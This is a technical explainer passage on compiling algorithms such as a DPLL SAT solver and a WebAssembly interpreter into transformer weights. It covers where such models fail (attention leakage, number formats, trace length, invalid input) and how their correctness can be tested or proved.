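The difference comes from deduction. At 4.26 clauses per variable, each variable occurs in about 13 clauses, so a few guesses usually leave many clauses with a single open literal. The deductions that follow either complete the assignment or quickly reach a contradiction. One attempt takes at most 2*p* + 1 tokens, which is 41 for 20 variables, so a trace of 485 tokens has room for only about a dozen full-length attempts, or more if they fail early. Exhaustive search would have to try more than a million assignments.

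The model also saves tokens by checking all clauses at once. Earlier constructions that imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, generate at least one token for every step of the machine, which has to read the formula symbol by symbol. Here the worst-case limit on generated tokens doesn't depend on the number of clauses. The work for each token still increases with the length of the text, because every attention head compares the current position with all earlier ones.

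The shorter bound describes what happened on these formulas and is not a guarantee. It still grows exponentially, doubling with every 12.5 additional variables, apart from the factor 8*p*. A formula chosen to make deduction difficult could require a much longer trace than any in the tests while staying within 20 variables and 88 clauses. The specification covers that case, but the attention heads would have to pick out the right tokens from a longer text than anyone has run the model on.

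## On which inputs does a compiled model stop following its program?

DPLL works for formulas of any size, but a transformer compiled from it has a fixed number of weights and makes small arithmetic errors, so it stops following the program on some inputs. The construction usually shows which inputs these are and what goes wrong.

### Inputs that are too large

A solver compiled for 20 variables has no token for x21, so looking up `21` in its vocabulary produces an error before the network computes anything. Adding the token would not help, because the vectors for clauses and assignments have 40 entries and no weight handles a 41st. Trained models often fail on inputs larger than those in their training data, and compiled weights do not generalise past their design range either. The builder can easily fix this by compiling the program again with a higher limit.

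The solver would very probably handle a formula with 100 clauses correctly, although this exceeds the limit of 88 and the construction doesn't guarantee it. Such a formula contains no unknown tokens, and each of its clauses still gets a vector. The code that Pan and colleagues compiled uses the number 88 only as the multiplier that turns the deduction head's average back into a sum. The multiplier would be too small only if more than 88 clauses had exactly one non-false literal at the same moment. Even if all 100 did, a literal that occurs in just one of them would get a value of 0.88 instead of 1, which is still enough to rank it first among the output tokens.

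Some constructions also limit the length of the text. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) compile Turing machines into transformers that store each token's position as a binary number with *r* digits. The text has to stay shorter than 2^*r* tokens, which is 1,024 for *r* = 10. Each extra digit doubles the limit and adds little to the network's size, but every finished network still has a limit.

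### Attention that leaks onto the wrong tokens

Softmax always gives some weight to the wrong positions, and the total can grow with the length of the text. Suppose a head should read from one of *n* positions. That position has the highest score, *s*\*, and every other score is at least δ lower. The share of the weight that goes to the wrong positions is

$$\frac{\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} e^{\beta s_j}}{e^{\beta s^*}+\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} e^{\beta s_j}} \;\le\; \frac{(n-1)\,e^{\beta(s^*-\delta)}}{e^{\beta s^*}} \;=\; (n-1)\,e^{-\beta\delta}$$

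The inequality holds because each wrong score is at most *s*\* − δ and leaving the wrong positions out of the denominator can only increase the fraction. In the worst case, where every wrong score is exactly *s*\* − δ, the share is (*n* − 1)*e*^(−βδ) divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*e*^(−βδ).

If βδ = 10, each wrong position has 0.000045 times the attention weight of the right one. In the worst case, about 1.4% of the attention weight can go to wrong positions when there are 320 positions, and 48% when there are 20,000, even though the network's parameters are the same.

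The leakage stays below a small share ε if β is at least ln((*n* − 1)/ε)/δ. If δ stays the same, this threshold grows slowly with *n*. Going from a thousand tokens to a million raises the required βδ by only 6.9.

In the SAT solver, the logical tests have a gap of ½. The contradiction test, for example, scores the start marker −0.5 and a clause with one non-false literal −1. With β = 20, βδ is again 10. A penalty of 20 points on all tokens that don't end a clause makes their leakage negligible, so the total leakage depends on the number of clauses, not the length of the text. If all 88 clauses have exactly one non-false literal, about 0.4% of the weight leaks, and the head outputs 0.004 instead of 0. With β = 10, it would output 0.37.

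A later layer can magnify such an error when it turns the head's output into a yes or a no. Feed-forward layers compute continuous functions, so they can't jump from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues therefore build the test "is *x* greater than 0?" as a ramp that rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at a chosen tolerance. They warn that inputs on the ramp "are to be avoided". With a tolerance of 0.01, a leak of 0.004 would become 0.4.

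Pan and colleagues measured the overall effect by varying β and running the solver on the "marginal" test sets, the pairs of formulas that differ in a single literal. The solver answered every formula correctly when β was 17.5 or higher. At lower values it made mistakes, more often on formulas with more variables. Judging by the contradiction test, one reason may be that larger formulas have more clauses onto which attention can leak. They also tend to have longer traces, which give the model more chances to write a wrong token.

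Pan and colleagues chose a β of 20, which leaves only a modest margin. At a gap of ½, the leakage per clause is 3.5 times smaller with this β than with a β of 17.5. The threshold is also specific to these formulas, and other kinds might need a higher β.

The solver's position lookup doesn't have this problem. It scores each position *j* as −(*s* − *j*)², so the closest wrong positions score 1 below the correct one, and scores fall quickly with distance. At β = 20, about four billionths of the attention leaks to wrong positions, and a longer text hardly adds to that.

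The *layer-norm hash*, a lookup method in Yang and colleagues' cookbook, is at the other extreme. It stores position *x* as the direction of the vector (*x*, 1). This is useful when a position is available only as a fraction of some other number, because rescaling a vector doesn't change its direction. But (100, 1) and (101, 1) point in almost the same direction. By the cookbook's formula, the gap δ between the right position and its neighbour is about 0.00016 at position 10 and 0.00000002 at position 100. Reaching βδ = 10 would take a β of about 60,000 at position 10 and 500 million at position 100.

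Brösamle and Eckstein note that several earlier constructions have shrinking gaps and would need unrealistically large weights to work with softmax. In their own construction, every entry of the residual stream is −1, 0 or 1, so dot products are whole numbers and two different ones are at least 1 apart however long the text is. After each attention layer, an extra feed-forward layer moves any value within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number, so errors don't build up across layers. For texts of up to *N* tokens, they prove that a βδ of ln(96*N*) is enough, which is 11.5 for a thousand tokens and 18.4 for a million.

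This kind of clean-up works because there are only three values to restore. If an entry could hold any count up to the length of the text, the clean-up layer would have to grow with that length.

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) lists general ways to imitate hard attention on texts of any length. The builder can sharpen attention, round the values, use certain kinds of layer normalisation, or use position embeddings that grow without limit. Without any of these, the difference between a yes and a no cannot stay the same size as texts get longer. The SAT solver's position numbers do grow without limit, but large numbers cause a different problem.

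### Numbers that don't fit the format

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number from −256 to 256, but only even numbers between 256 and 512, and only multiples of four between 512 and 1,024. The standard rounding rule turns 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258, into 256. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, had to work within these limits when they compiled a small story generator into a Qwen model.

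A counter that goes up by 1 at each step therefore gets stuck at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Sums can also depend on the order of the steps. Adding 1 to 256 a hundred times gives 256, while adding 100 at once gives 356. Graphics processors often add up a matrix product at higher precision and round only the result, so the same weights can produce different outputs in different software.

Comparisons can fail too. A common way to test whether a whole number *z* has reached a threshold θ is to compute ReLU(*z* − θ + 1) − ReLU(*z* − θ), which should be 1 if *z* ≥ θ and 0 otherwise. If *z* is 256 above the threshold, the first term should be 257, but bfloat16 rounds it to 256. The difference is then 0, so the network treats *z* as if it were below the threshold. Chawla and Dhiman avoid this by designing their circuits so that no intermediate value goes beyond 256.

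Storing counts as fractions doesn't avoid the limit. In bfloat16, 1/300 and 1/301 round to the same number, so a network that recovers a count from an average, as Tracr's sorting network does, would compute the same count from both.

The compiled SAT solver would break in bfloat16 on the same formulas it solved in the tests. It stores each token's position as a plain number, and a 20-variable formula has more than 320 tokens, so some neighbouring tokens would get the same position number. The solver also uses the squares of these numbers. The square of 320 is 102,400, and at that size bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 512, but the position lookup relies on score differences as small as 1. Converting the model to bfloat16 to save memory would therefore change the computation, even with the same program and input.

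PyTorch's default 32-bit format exactly represents every whole number up to 16,777,216, which is 4,096 squared. Past position 4,096, the rounding error in the position's square can be as large as the gap of 1, so the lookup is no longer reliable.

An alternative to higher precision is to spread large numbers over many entries so that each entry stays small. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is enough for their construction, which does this, up to contexts of around 10³⁸ tokens. They add that the same kind of rounding can break some earlier constructions at short context lengths, even with 32 bits. A statement of a compiled model's design range should therefore include the number format.

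### Traces that run too long

The theorem about the SAT solver covers traces far longer than any in the tests. In the proof, the weights and the number of bits needed to store them depend on the longest possible text. But the network that Pan and colleagues ran has a fixed β of 20 and the precision of an ordinary PyTorch model. The proof therefore shows that suitable weights exist for the longest traces, but not that this network has them.

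With 32-bit numbers, position 4,096 leaves room for about 90 full-length attempts after the formula, which takes up at most 354 tokens. A formula that needed many more attempts would still be in the design range, but the solver would look up positions that its arithmetic can't reliably tell apart. Before position 4,096, small numerical errors don't add up across tokens, because greedy decoding discards them each time the model picks a token. But once an error is large enough to change a token, the wrong token becomes part of the text that the model uses as the record of its search.

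The software that runs the model may have its own limit, the context window. If it stops at that limit, the user gets no answer, which is easy to notice. Some software instead drops the oldest tokens to make room, which would be worse for this solver. It would drop the start marker first, and the contradiction test needs that marker to output 0. Without it, the model would find a contradiction at every step and could write `UNSAT` for a satisfiable formula.

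A safer way to save space would be to delete old attempts. The solver reads only the formula, the current attempt and the previous one, so a program could remove the rest and renumber the remaining tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein build a similar idea into the model. Their transformer regularly writes a summary of its current state and continues from that alone. The length of the text then depends on how much memory the computation needs, so a computation with millions of steps can fit into a short context.

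### Inputs that aren't valid formulas

The solver's specification covers only valid formulas. In their proof, Pan and colleagues translate the text into a formula and a partial assignment. If the text can't be translated, they mark it as a failure and prove nothing about what the model does with it, so the model's response is what programmers call *undefined behaviour*. A conventional program might stop with an error message when given invalid input, but a transformer produces a next token for any sequence of known tokens.

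The formula x1 and (not x1 or x2) is true when both variables are true. Its correct input is `1 0 -1 2 0`, between the start marker and the end-of-formula marker. At the end-of-formula marker, the network takes the literals since the previous separator as its current assignment. Normally there are none, because a `0` comes directly before the marker. If that last `0` is missing, the literals are `-1` and `2`, so the network treats the last clause as an assignment in which x1 is false. This contradicts the first clause, and since the text contains no guess, the rules in the compiled code produce `UNSAT`, a wrong answer that looks just like a correct one.

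Two other kinds of irregular input are harmless. The proof assumes that no clause contains both a variable and its negation, as (x1 or not x1) does, but the network handles such a clause correctly because the clause counts as true once x1 has a value. If a clause lists the same literal twice, as in `1 1 0`, the network counts two non-false literals instead of one and fails to deduce that x1 must be true. It then has to guess x1, which may take a few extra tokens but doesn't change the answer.

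An ordinary program can check the format of each input and reject anything invalid before it reaches the network. This is much easier than trying to work out how the network would handle every possible formatting mistake, which would be hopeless.

### Which failures can users predict or detect?

Users can rule out some of these failures by looking at the input, while others show up only during the run or not at all.

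| Cause | Predictable before the run? | Visible during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Too many variables | Yes, by counting them | Yes, as an error |
| Softmax leakage | Partly: the bound shows which inputs are safe, but only experiments show where errors begin | Not from the answer alone |
| Number format | Yes, if the largest possible number is known | Not from the answer alone |
| Long trace | Usually not | Yes, by counting tokens |
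| Invalid formula | Yes, with a format check | Not from the answer alone |

Trace length is hard to predict because it depends on how many guesses turn out to be wrong, and no known method can work that out quickly for every formula. Mistakes in the construction are also unpredictable, since a builder who knew about them would have fixed them. Yang and colleagues publish automatically generated tests with the code for their recipes. The tests can catch some of these mistakes, but only on the inputs they cover.

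A builder can also monitor the network's internal values, because the construction determines what each one should be. In Brösamle and Eckstein's design, for example, an entry more than ¼ away from each of −1, 0 and 1 after an attention layer is a warning sign, even if the next token is still correct.

An ordinary program can check the SAT solver's output more directly. If the answer is `SAT`, the program confirms that every clause contains at least one literal from the final attempt. If the answer is `UNSAT`, there is no assignment to check, so the program replays the trace instead. Each literal without a `D` must follow from a clause or reverse the last guess, each `[BT]` must come after a real contradiction, and the final contradiction must occur in an attempt without guesses. Pan and colleagues used this kind of check to grade every step of their trained models.

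Replaying a trace requires no search, and it catches a wrong answer whether the cause was leakage, rounding or something unforeseen. The checker must read the formula correctly and independently of the network, or it could repeat the network's mistake. The method doesn't work on a network that produces its answer in a single pass, like Tracr's list reversal, because there are no written steps to check.

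## Can a compiled model be proved correct on inputs nobody has tested?

The compiled SAT solver made no mistakes on 102,000 test formulas. If it failed on a fraction *q* of formulas like these, it would pass all of *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. This probability is 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. For *n* = 102,000, that is 0.003%, which is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the solver would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

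The bound holds only for the mix of formulas tested, with equal numbers from each of 51 sets. Any failures could all lie in a single set, and the bound for one set is the 0.15% mentioned earlier, about fifty times as high. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but the "marginal" sets consist of nearly identical pairs. Counting each pair as one test leaves 85,000 tests and raises the overall bound slightly, to 0.0035%.

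More testing lowers the bound on the failure rate only slowly. Getting it down to one in a million would take three million formulas without a failure, and that bound would still allow the model to fail on 10¹⁹¹ of the 10¹⁹⁷ possible formulas.

Random tests don't show how the solver handles formulas that the sampling method never produces. One example is the puzzle of putting four pigeons into three holes so that no two share a hole. As a SAT formula, it has 12 variables, one for each combination of a pigeon and a hole. Four three-literal clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and 18 two-literal clauses rule out sharing. The formula is unsatisfiable and well within the solver's design range. No test set could have contained it, because the test formulas had only three-literal clauses and more than four clauses per variable, while this one includes two-literal clauses and has fewer than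 two clauses per variable. Larger versions of the puzzle are a classic hard case for DPLL. The failure rate also matters little to someone who wants the solver to fail, because they need only one formula it gets wrong.

A proof can cover all these formulas at once. It may be about the construction on paper, the compiler, or the finished weights, but only a proof about the weights deals directly with the network that people run.

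### Matching the solver's text to DPLL

Pan and colleagues base their proof on an abstract version of DPLL that Robert Nieuwenhuis, Albert Oliveras and Cesare Tinelli described in 2005. Each state consists of the formula and the list of literals assigned so far, with the guesses marked. A few rules determine when a guess, a deduction or a reversal is legal. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues proved that every sequence of legal steps eventually stops with the right answer, whichever literals the procedure guesses. Pan and colleagues therefore only need to prove that the transformer never makes an illegal step, not that it guesses well.

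To do this, Pan and colleagues define a translation from text to states, which reads off the formula and the current attempt. The trace from the earlier example, `D -1 2 [BT] 1 3 SAT`, translates like this:

| Tokens added | Assignment afterwards | Step in DPLL |
|---|---|---|
| none | empty | start |
| `D -1` | not x1 (guess) | guess |
| `2` | not x1 (guess), x2 | deduction |
| `[BT] 1` | x1 | reversal of the last guess |
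| `3` | x1, x3 | deduction |
| `SAT` | x1, x3 | stop with "satisfiable" |

The proof then works by induction. Before the model writes anything, the text translates to DPLL's starting state. Whenever the text translates to a state that DPLL can reach, the model eventually writes enough tokens to bring it to a legal next state. The model therefore follows a legal run of DPLL from start to finish, and all such runs end with the right answer. The argument doesn't depend on how the formula was sampled, so it applies to the pigeon puzzle as much as to the test formulas.

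An early version of the paper describes the relationship as a one-to-one correspondence between steps. A revised version replaces this with *refinement*, which allows several tokens for each step of DPLL. Refinement fits better because a guess takes two tokens, and the model may copy dozens of tokens after `[BT]` before it reaches the reversed guess.

The revised proof still has a gap here. Its list of what the model writes in each situation has no entry for copying or for reversing a guess. In the example, the current attempt is empty just after `[BT]` and there is nothing to deduce, so by the list, the model should write `D`, but it writes `1`.

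The gap looks easy to close. The model copies everything before the last guess and then writes the guess's opposite. The text then translates to exactly the state that DPLL reaches by reversing the guess, so the induction can skip the incomplete texts in between. But Pan and colleagues wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical prose. A proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the rules of logic, would have rejected the list as it stands.

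The step from rules to weights involves a bigger assumption. The induction is about a set of rules for choosing the next token. Pan and colleagues separately claim that a seven-layer transformer can follow these rules, but they "only argue from a high level" because the construction is so complex. They rely on two lemmas about attention from earlier work. These lemmas cover softmax as well as hard attention, but they require a sufficient gap between the scores of right and wrong positions, and they let the weights grow with the length of the text, whereas the compiled network's weights are fixed. They also assume exact arithmetic.

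### The formula in the paper and the code that ran

The output layer's scoring formula, another step between the rules and the weights, mistakenly ranks `[BT]` above `UNSAT` in both the early and the revised version of the preprint. It does so whenever some clause is false, which is always the case when `UNSAT` is the correct token. A model built from this scoring formula could therefore never write `UNSAT`, and it would fail on the unsatisfiable half of the formulas in the "marginal" sets.

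The same formula also mistakenly leaves out the condition that keeps the model from writing `[BT]` twice in a row. If Pan and colleagues had used this formula in their otherwise correct program, the model would begin the example with `D -1 2 [BT] [BT]`. At the second `[BT]`, the previous attempt is the empty stretch between the two markers, so there is no guess to reverse. The model would start again from nothing, guess "not x1" again, and repeat this until it ran out of space. So it would also fail on satisfiable formulas whenever it made a wrong guess.

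The code in the appendix has neither mistake. It gives `UNSAT` a priority of 15 and `[BT]` a priority of 14, and it includes the missing condition. The network that solved the 102,000 formulas came from this code, so the mistakes don't affect the network's results.

Checking the induction or running the network would not reveal these mistakes, because neither uses the formula; the induction uses the rules instead. No theorem guarantees that the paper proof and the working model agree. They agree here because the programmers did not copy the faulty line.

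Testing easily catches mistakes this large, since they cause wrong answers on a big share of all formulas. Ruling out rare failures requires a proof, and it matters a great deal whether that proof is about the model that actually runs on the computer.

### Keeping small errors small for ever

A much older guarantee deals with numerical errors directly. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) wrote automata into the weights of recurrent networks, a type of network common before transformers. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For example, an automaton with two states can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s by switching states only when it reads a 1.

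A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time, updating a vector of fixed length. In Omlin and Giles's networks, each update multiplies the current state by the current input symbol, so each symbol can change the state in its own way. The results then pass through the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which gets close to 0 and 1 but never reaches them. The stored state is therefore always slightly off, and the network uses it to calculate the next one.

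Whether the errors grow depends on the size of the weights. Take the simplest possible case, a single neuron that has to remember a 1 for as long as nothing else happens. Its update rule is

$$x_{t+1} = \sigma\big(H\,(x_t - \tfrac12)\big)$$

where *H* is the strength of the weights. With *H* = 8 and a starting value of 1, the next values are 0.982 and 0.979, and after that the value stays at about 0.979 for ever. With *H* = 3, the values are 0.818, 0.722 and 0.660, and they keep sinking towards 0.5, where the neuron no longer distinguishes a 1 from a 0. The dividing line is *H* = 4. Above it, there is one stable value near 1 and another near 0, and the neuron returns to them after a small disturbance.

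In a complete network, every neuron also receives a little unwanted input from the others, so the weights usually have to be stronger. Omlin and Giles prove that their construction can still keep the states stable, and that the network classifies strings of any length correctly. Recurrent networks trained to imitate an automaton can become less accurate as strings get longer, which Omlin and Giles attribute to instability in the learned states.

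A companion paper, *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, examines how strong the weights must be. In its worst-case analysis, the required strength increases with the size of the automaton. But in experiments with random automata of 10, 100 and 1,000 states, nearly the same strength was enough every time. Omlin and Giles also found extreme automata that needed stronger weights as they got bigger. Following the theorem will therefore often make the weights stronger than necessary, but relying on experience with typical automata could make them too weak for an unusual one.

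This guarantee has no length limit because the recurrent network doesn't access earlier symbols again. A chain-of-thought transformer similarly corrects small errors when greedy decoding replaces a slightly blurred result with an exact token, but its attention heads still have to search a growing text. The proof for recurrent networks assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding probably does little harm in practice if the errors are small enough for the network to correct like any other disturbance.

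However, the network can only do what a finite automaton can. It has a fixed number of states, so it can't even check whether brackets balance if they may be nested to any depth.

### A compiler with a correctness theorem

Pan and colleagues would need a new proof for a different algorithm, but a proof about a compiler covers every program written in its language. *Compiling to transformers*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, gives such a proof for the language Cajal.

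Two earlier papers introduced simpler versions of the language. In *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025), programs work with true and false values and with functions, including functions that take other functions as input. These programs compile to neurons that compute linear maps. *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) adds whole numbers and a way to repeat a step, and compiles the repetition into a recurrent network.

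Cajal has a *linear* type system, which requires programs to use each variable exactly once. Without this restriction, some programs would have no equivalent among the linear neurons. For example, a function that could use its input twice might multiply *x* by itself. Doubling the input would then quadruple the output, whereas doubling the input to a linear map doubles its output.

As a simple example of compilation, let the vector [1, 0] stand for true and [0, 1] for false. The compiler can then turn the program "if *x* then false else true" into a matrix that swaps the two entries. The program maps true to false, and the matrix maps [1, 0] to [0, 1], so the two agree on this input.

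A correctness theorem has to establish this agreement for all programs, and in both directions. *Soundness* means that if the program evaluates to "false", the neurons output the vector for "false". *Adequacy* is the converse, that the program evaluates to "false" if the neurons output that vector. Together, they let a programmer work out from the program alone what the neurons will and won't do.

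The transformer version of Cajal adds *free variables*, names that a program uses without defining them. Tracr and other earlier compilers accept only closed programs, which must specify the whole algorithm. A Cajal program can specify part of the network's behaviour and leave the rest to gradient descent. In the experiments, the researchers compiled a conditional reverse program, which reverses a sequence only in certain cases, into an attention head. The transformer learned to use the program during training. The researchers' main aim is to test interpretability methods on trained networks in which at least one part is known.

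In such a mixed network, a correct compiler guarantees the right result only when the trained part supplies the right values. Suppose the compiled part is the swapping matrix and the trained part sends it [0.6, 0.4]. The matrix correctly returns [0.4, 0.6], but neither vector stands for true or false, so the program does not specify what should happen next. The trained part could also send a valid vector such as [1, 0] when the right value was "false". And if gradient descent changes the compiled weights themselves, the theorem no longer applies to them.

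A correct compiler also reproduces every mistake in the program. If the code for the SAT solver had contained the faulty scoring formula, even a provably correct compiler would have turned it into a network that never writes `UNSAT`. A full guarantee therefore needs one proof that the program solves the problem and another that the compiler preserves what the program does. Pan and colleagues provide most of the first proof for the SAT solver, but not the second. Instead, PARAT lets programmers test the finished network against the program on inputs they choose.

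The number format creates another gap between the proof and the running model. The theorem in *Compiling to recurrent neurons*, for instance, connects programs to the equations that describe the neurons, but a computer running the network only approximates those equations.

### Proofs about the finished weights

The most direct approach is to start from the weights as the computer loads them. A network as small as Tracr's list reversal can be proved correct by running it on every possible input, which also accounts for any effects of softmax and rounding on that particular machine.

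Larger networks need a proof method that takes less computation than checking every input. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for one using small transformers that output the largest of *K* numbers. They used an explanation of how the network works to write a verifier, a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the aim is to prove a bound as close as possible to the true accuracy with as little computation as possible. The bound holds in the worst case, so a poor explanation makes it weaker but not false.

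A simplified example shows how much checking an explanation can save. Suppose a network should output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. One attention head gives every number a score, and the network outputs the number that gets the most attention in total. The explanation is that larger numbers get higher scores. In the worst case, the largest number appears once and the other three are copies of a smaller number. The largest still gets the most attention if its score is higher by more than ln 3, or about 1.1. So it is enough to check that each number from 1 to 63 scores more than 1.1 above the next smaller number, which takes 63 comparisons and covers all 16.8 million lists.

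Suppose one comparison fails because the score of 41 is only 1.0 above the score of 40. A simple verifier could count as wrong every list that contains 40 and has 41 as its largest number. There are 20,174 of these, so it would still prove an accuracy of at least 99.88%. The network actually gets only the four arrangements of 41, 40, 40 and 40 wrong. A more precise verifier could prove that, but it would need more steps.

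Gross and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in trained networks. A better understanding of the network allowed more efficient proofs, and the tightness of a bound was a useful measure of how faithful an explanation was. But they could not significantly shorten the part of the proof that deals with what the attention head copies to the output.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation of a trained network never accounts for everything in the weights, and what is left over looks like noise. A worst-case proof has to allow for all of this noise adding up in the wrong direction. For example, a hundred leftover terms of size 0.01 could add up to 1, although with random signs their sum would usually be around 0.1. These overestimates compound across layers, and with enough layers the bound becomes useless. They suggest that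 future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases instead.

Their networks had a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, so they were far simpler than a language model. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tries to make the problem manageable by narrowing the claim. The method extracts the circuit that a transformer uses for one task, and considers only a finite set of inputs and a few candidate output tokens. An automatic solver can then check properties of the circuit, such as whether each connection is necessary. The result is a proof, but it covers only the chosen inputs.

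Compiled models should suit such proofs much better than trained ones. The builder already has the explanation, and weights that serve no purpose are exactly zero, so there is little structureless noise to add up. The leakage bound for the SAT solver's contradiction test is a small proof of this kind. It covers every formula of up to 88 clauses, though it doesn't account for rounding.

A proof for the whole solver would need similar bounds for all the heads and feed-forward layers, with rounding included. Greedy decoding discards numerical errors at every token, so the proof would not have to follow them through an entire trace. It would only have to show that the right token gets the highest score for every text the solver can produce up to a certain length. The proof by Brösamle and Eckstein, who calculate how sharp attention must be for a given number of tokens, is already close to this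 form. For the SAT solver, such a proof would also establish the trace length up to which this particular network is certain to follow DPLL, which neither the existing theorem nor the 102,000 tests provide.

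## Can a transformer be compiled to run any program?

A proof about the SAT solver's weights would not apply to a transformer that sorts lists, because sorting needs different weights. Builders can avoid starting again for every task by compiling an *interpreter*, a program that reads another program and carries it out one instruction at a time. The weights stay the same, and the program becomes part of the input, along with its data. An ordinary computer likewise runs a new app without any change to its processor's circuits.

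### A computer with a single instruction

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, wrote an interpreter into a ten-layer transformer. The interpreter's programs use only one kind of instruction, SUBLEQ, which stands for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(*a*, *b*, *c*) subtracts the number at address *a* from the number at address *b* and stores the result at *b*. If the result is zero or negative, the program continues at instruction *c*. Otherwise it continues at the next instruction.

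With unlimited memory, this one instruction is enough to write any program. Suppose a program should add x to y, where x is 3, y is 4, and a spare memory cell z contains 0. Two instructions do it:

1. SUBLEQ(x, z, 2) stores 0 − 3 = −3 in z.
2. SUBLEQ(z, y, 3) stores 4 − (−3) = 7 in y.

Here *c* is always the next instruction, so it makes no difference whether the program jumps.

The network works on a grid of numbers instead of text. The last layer's output becomes the first layer's input, so Giannou and colleagues call the network a *looped transformer*. Each pass through the layers carries out one instruction. The first columns of the grid are a scratchpad for intermediate results, the next ones hold the data, and the rest hold the program, with one instruction per column. The scratchpad also contains the *program counter*, the address of the current instruction.

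Each column's address is a binary number with −1 in place of 0. With 1,024 columns, an address has ten entries, so its dot product with itself is 10 and its dot product with any other address is at most 8. This gap of 2 stays the same in larger grids, so the attention sharpness has to increase only slowly with the number of columns.

The second instruction of the example passes through the layers like this:

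| Layers | Step | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the instruction at the program counter into the scratchpad | The addresses of z and y, and the number 3 |
| 2 | Fetch the two numbers | −3 and 4 |
| 3–5 | Reverse the sign of the first number and add the second | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 6 | Write the result to memory | y becomes 7 |
| 7–9 | Check the sign of the result and update the program counter | 7 is positive, so go to the next instruction |
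| 10 | Remove small errors | Every entry returns to exactly −1, 0 or 1 |

The model writes the 7 to memory by having every memory column compare its own address with the one in the scratchpad. The column that matches copies the 7. The scratchpad can't send the 7 itself, because an attention head can only bring information to the position that makes the query.

A program ends with an instruction that changes nothing and jumps to itself, so further passes leave the answer as it is.

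Giannou and colleagues also built a more flexible version, FLEQ, which can replace the subtraction with functions such as matrix multiplication. With at most 13 layers, it can invert matrices or train a small neural network. But it can only approximate some of these functions. For reciprocals, the error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attention heads, so a bound ten times as tight requires a hundred times as many heads.

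### Percepta's interpreter and its fast lookups

An interpreter can also run inside a transformer that generates tokens. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes one for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C programs can be compiled to. The post appeared in March on Percepta's company blog, *Field Notes* (2026). The transformer has seven layers and a residual stream of only 36 dimensions.

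The input for adding 3 and 5 contains instructions to put 3 on the stack, put 5 on the stack, add them and output the result. A *stack* is a pile of numbers that a program adds to and removes from at the top. The model then writes a trace with the results 3, 5 and 8. Each result takes four tokens for the number and a fifth that records, among other things, how the stack's height changes. The three changes are +1, +1 and −1. An attention head that averages them gets 1/3, and multiplying this by the number of steps so far, 3, gives the current height, 1.

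The model can't overwrite anything, so it finds the current value at a memory address by searching the trace for the latest entry with that address. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all earlier ones. Over a million tokens, that adds up to about 500 billion comparisons per head.

Percepta solves this by giving each head queries and keys that are only two-dimensional. An entry for address *j* has the key (2*j*, −*j*²), and a lookup of address *i* uses the query (*i*, 1). The score is 2*ij* − *j*², the same as in the SAT solver's position lookup but without the −*i*² term. Omitting that term saves a dimension, and the matching address still scores highest because the term is the same for every key.

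For address 3, the keys of addresses 0 to 4 score 0, 5, 8, 9 and 8. Because the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, a search can find the peak without calculating them all. It compares the scores of two neighbouring keys in the middle, keeps the half on the higher-scoring side, and repeats. With a million keys in order, this takes about 20 rounds, and doubling the number of keys adds one more. A lookup therefore takes O(log *t*) time for a trace of *t* tokens.

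Tzamos describes this geometrically. Each key is a point in a plane, and the best match is the point furthest in the direction of the query. That point is always on the *convex hull*, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. The software updates this outline as the trace grows and searches only along it.

If a program has written to the same address several times, those entries have identical keys, and the lookup must return the latest. Adding a tiny bonus that increases along the trace to each entry's score can ensure this. The bonus must stay below 1 even at the end of the longest run, or a newer entry for a neighbouring address could score higher than the correct one.

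The shortcut also requires hard attention, since softmax gives some weight to every entry. The software actually uses hard attention, selecting only the token with the highest score, so the other tokens get no weight. But the weights then depend on special software. *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, a separate model with 258,000 parameters inspired by the post, needs a custom forward pass for this reason. Running such weights with ordinary softmax attention could give different answers.

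Percepta reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, over runs of millions of steps. In one demonstration, the model solved a famously hard Sudoku by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. A summary on daily.dev also mentions the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to match, for example, workers with jobs.

According to Tzamos, the transformer's execution is guaranteed to be correct if the Sudoku program is correct. That guarantee also requires the interpreter in the weights to be correct, and the post contains no proof that it is.

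### A rebuild, and doubts about the point of it

Percepta didn't release the weights with its post, so outsiders couldn't test the model itself. In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, @austegard.com describes a rebuild that an AI coding agent made from the post in a day and a half. The rebuild had 12 kinds of instruction and 964 compiled parameters. Its traces matched those of an ordinary interpreter token for token on every test program, including ones with loops and conditional jumps.

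The fast lookup also worked in the rebuild, where it was 35 times faster than a full scan at 50,000 entries. The rebuild showed that the speedup comes from the single peak in the scores, not from the hull leaving out many points. The keys lie on a parabola, so every key is on the hull.

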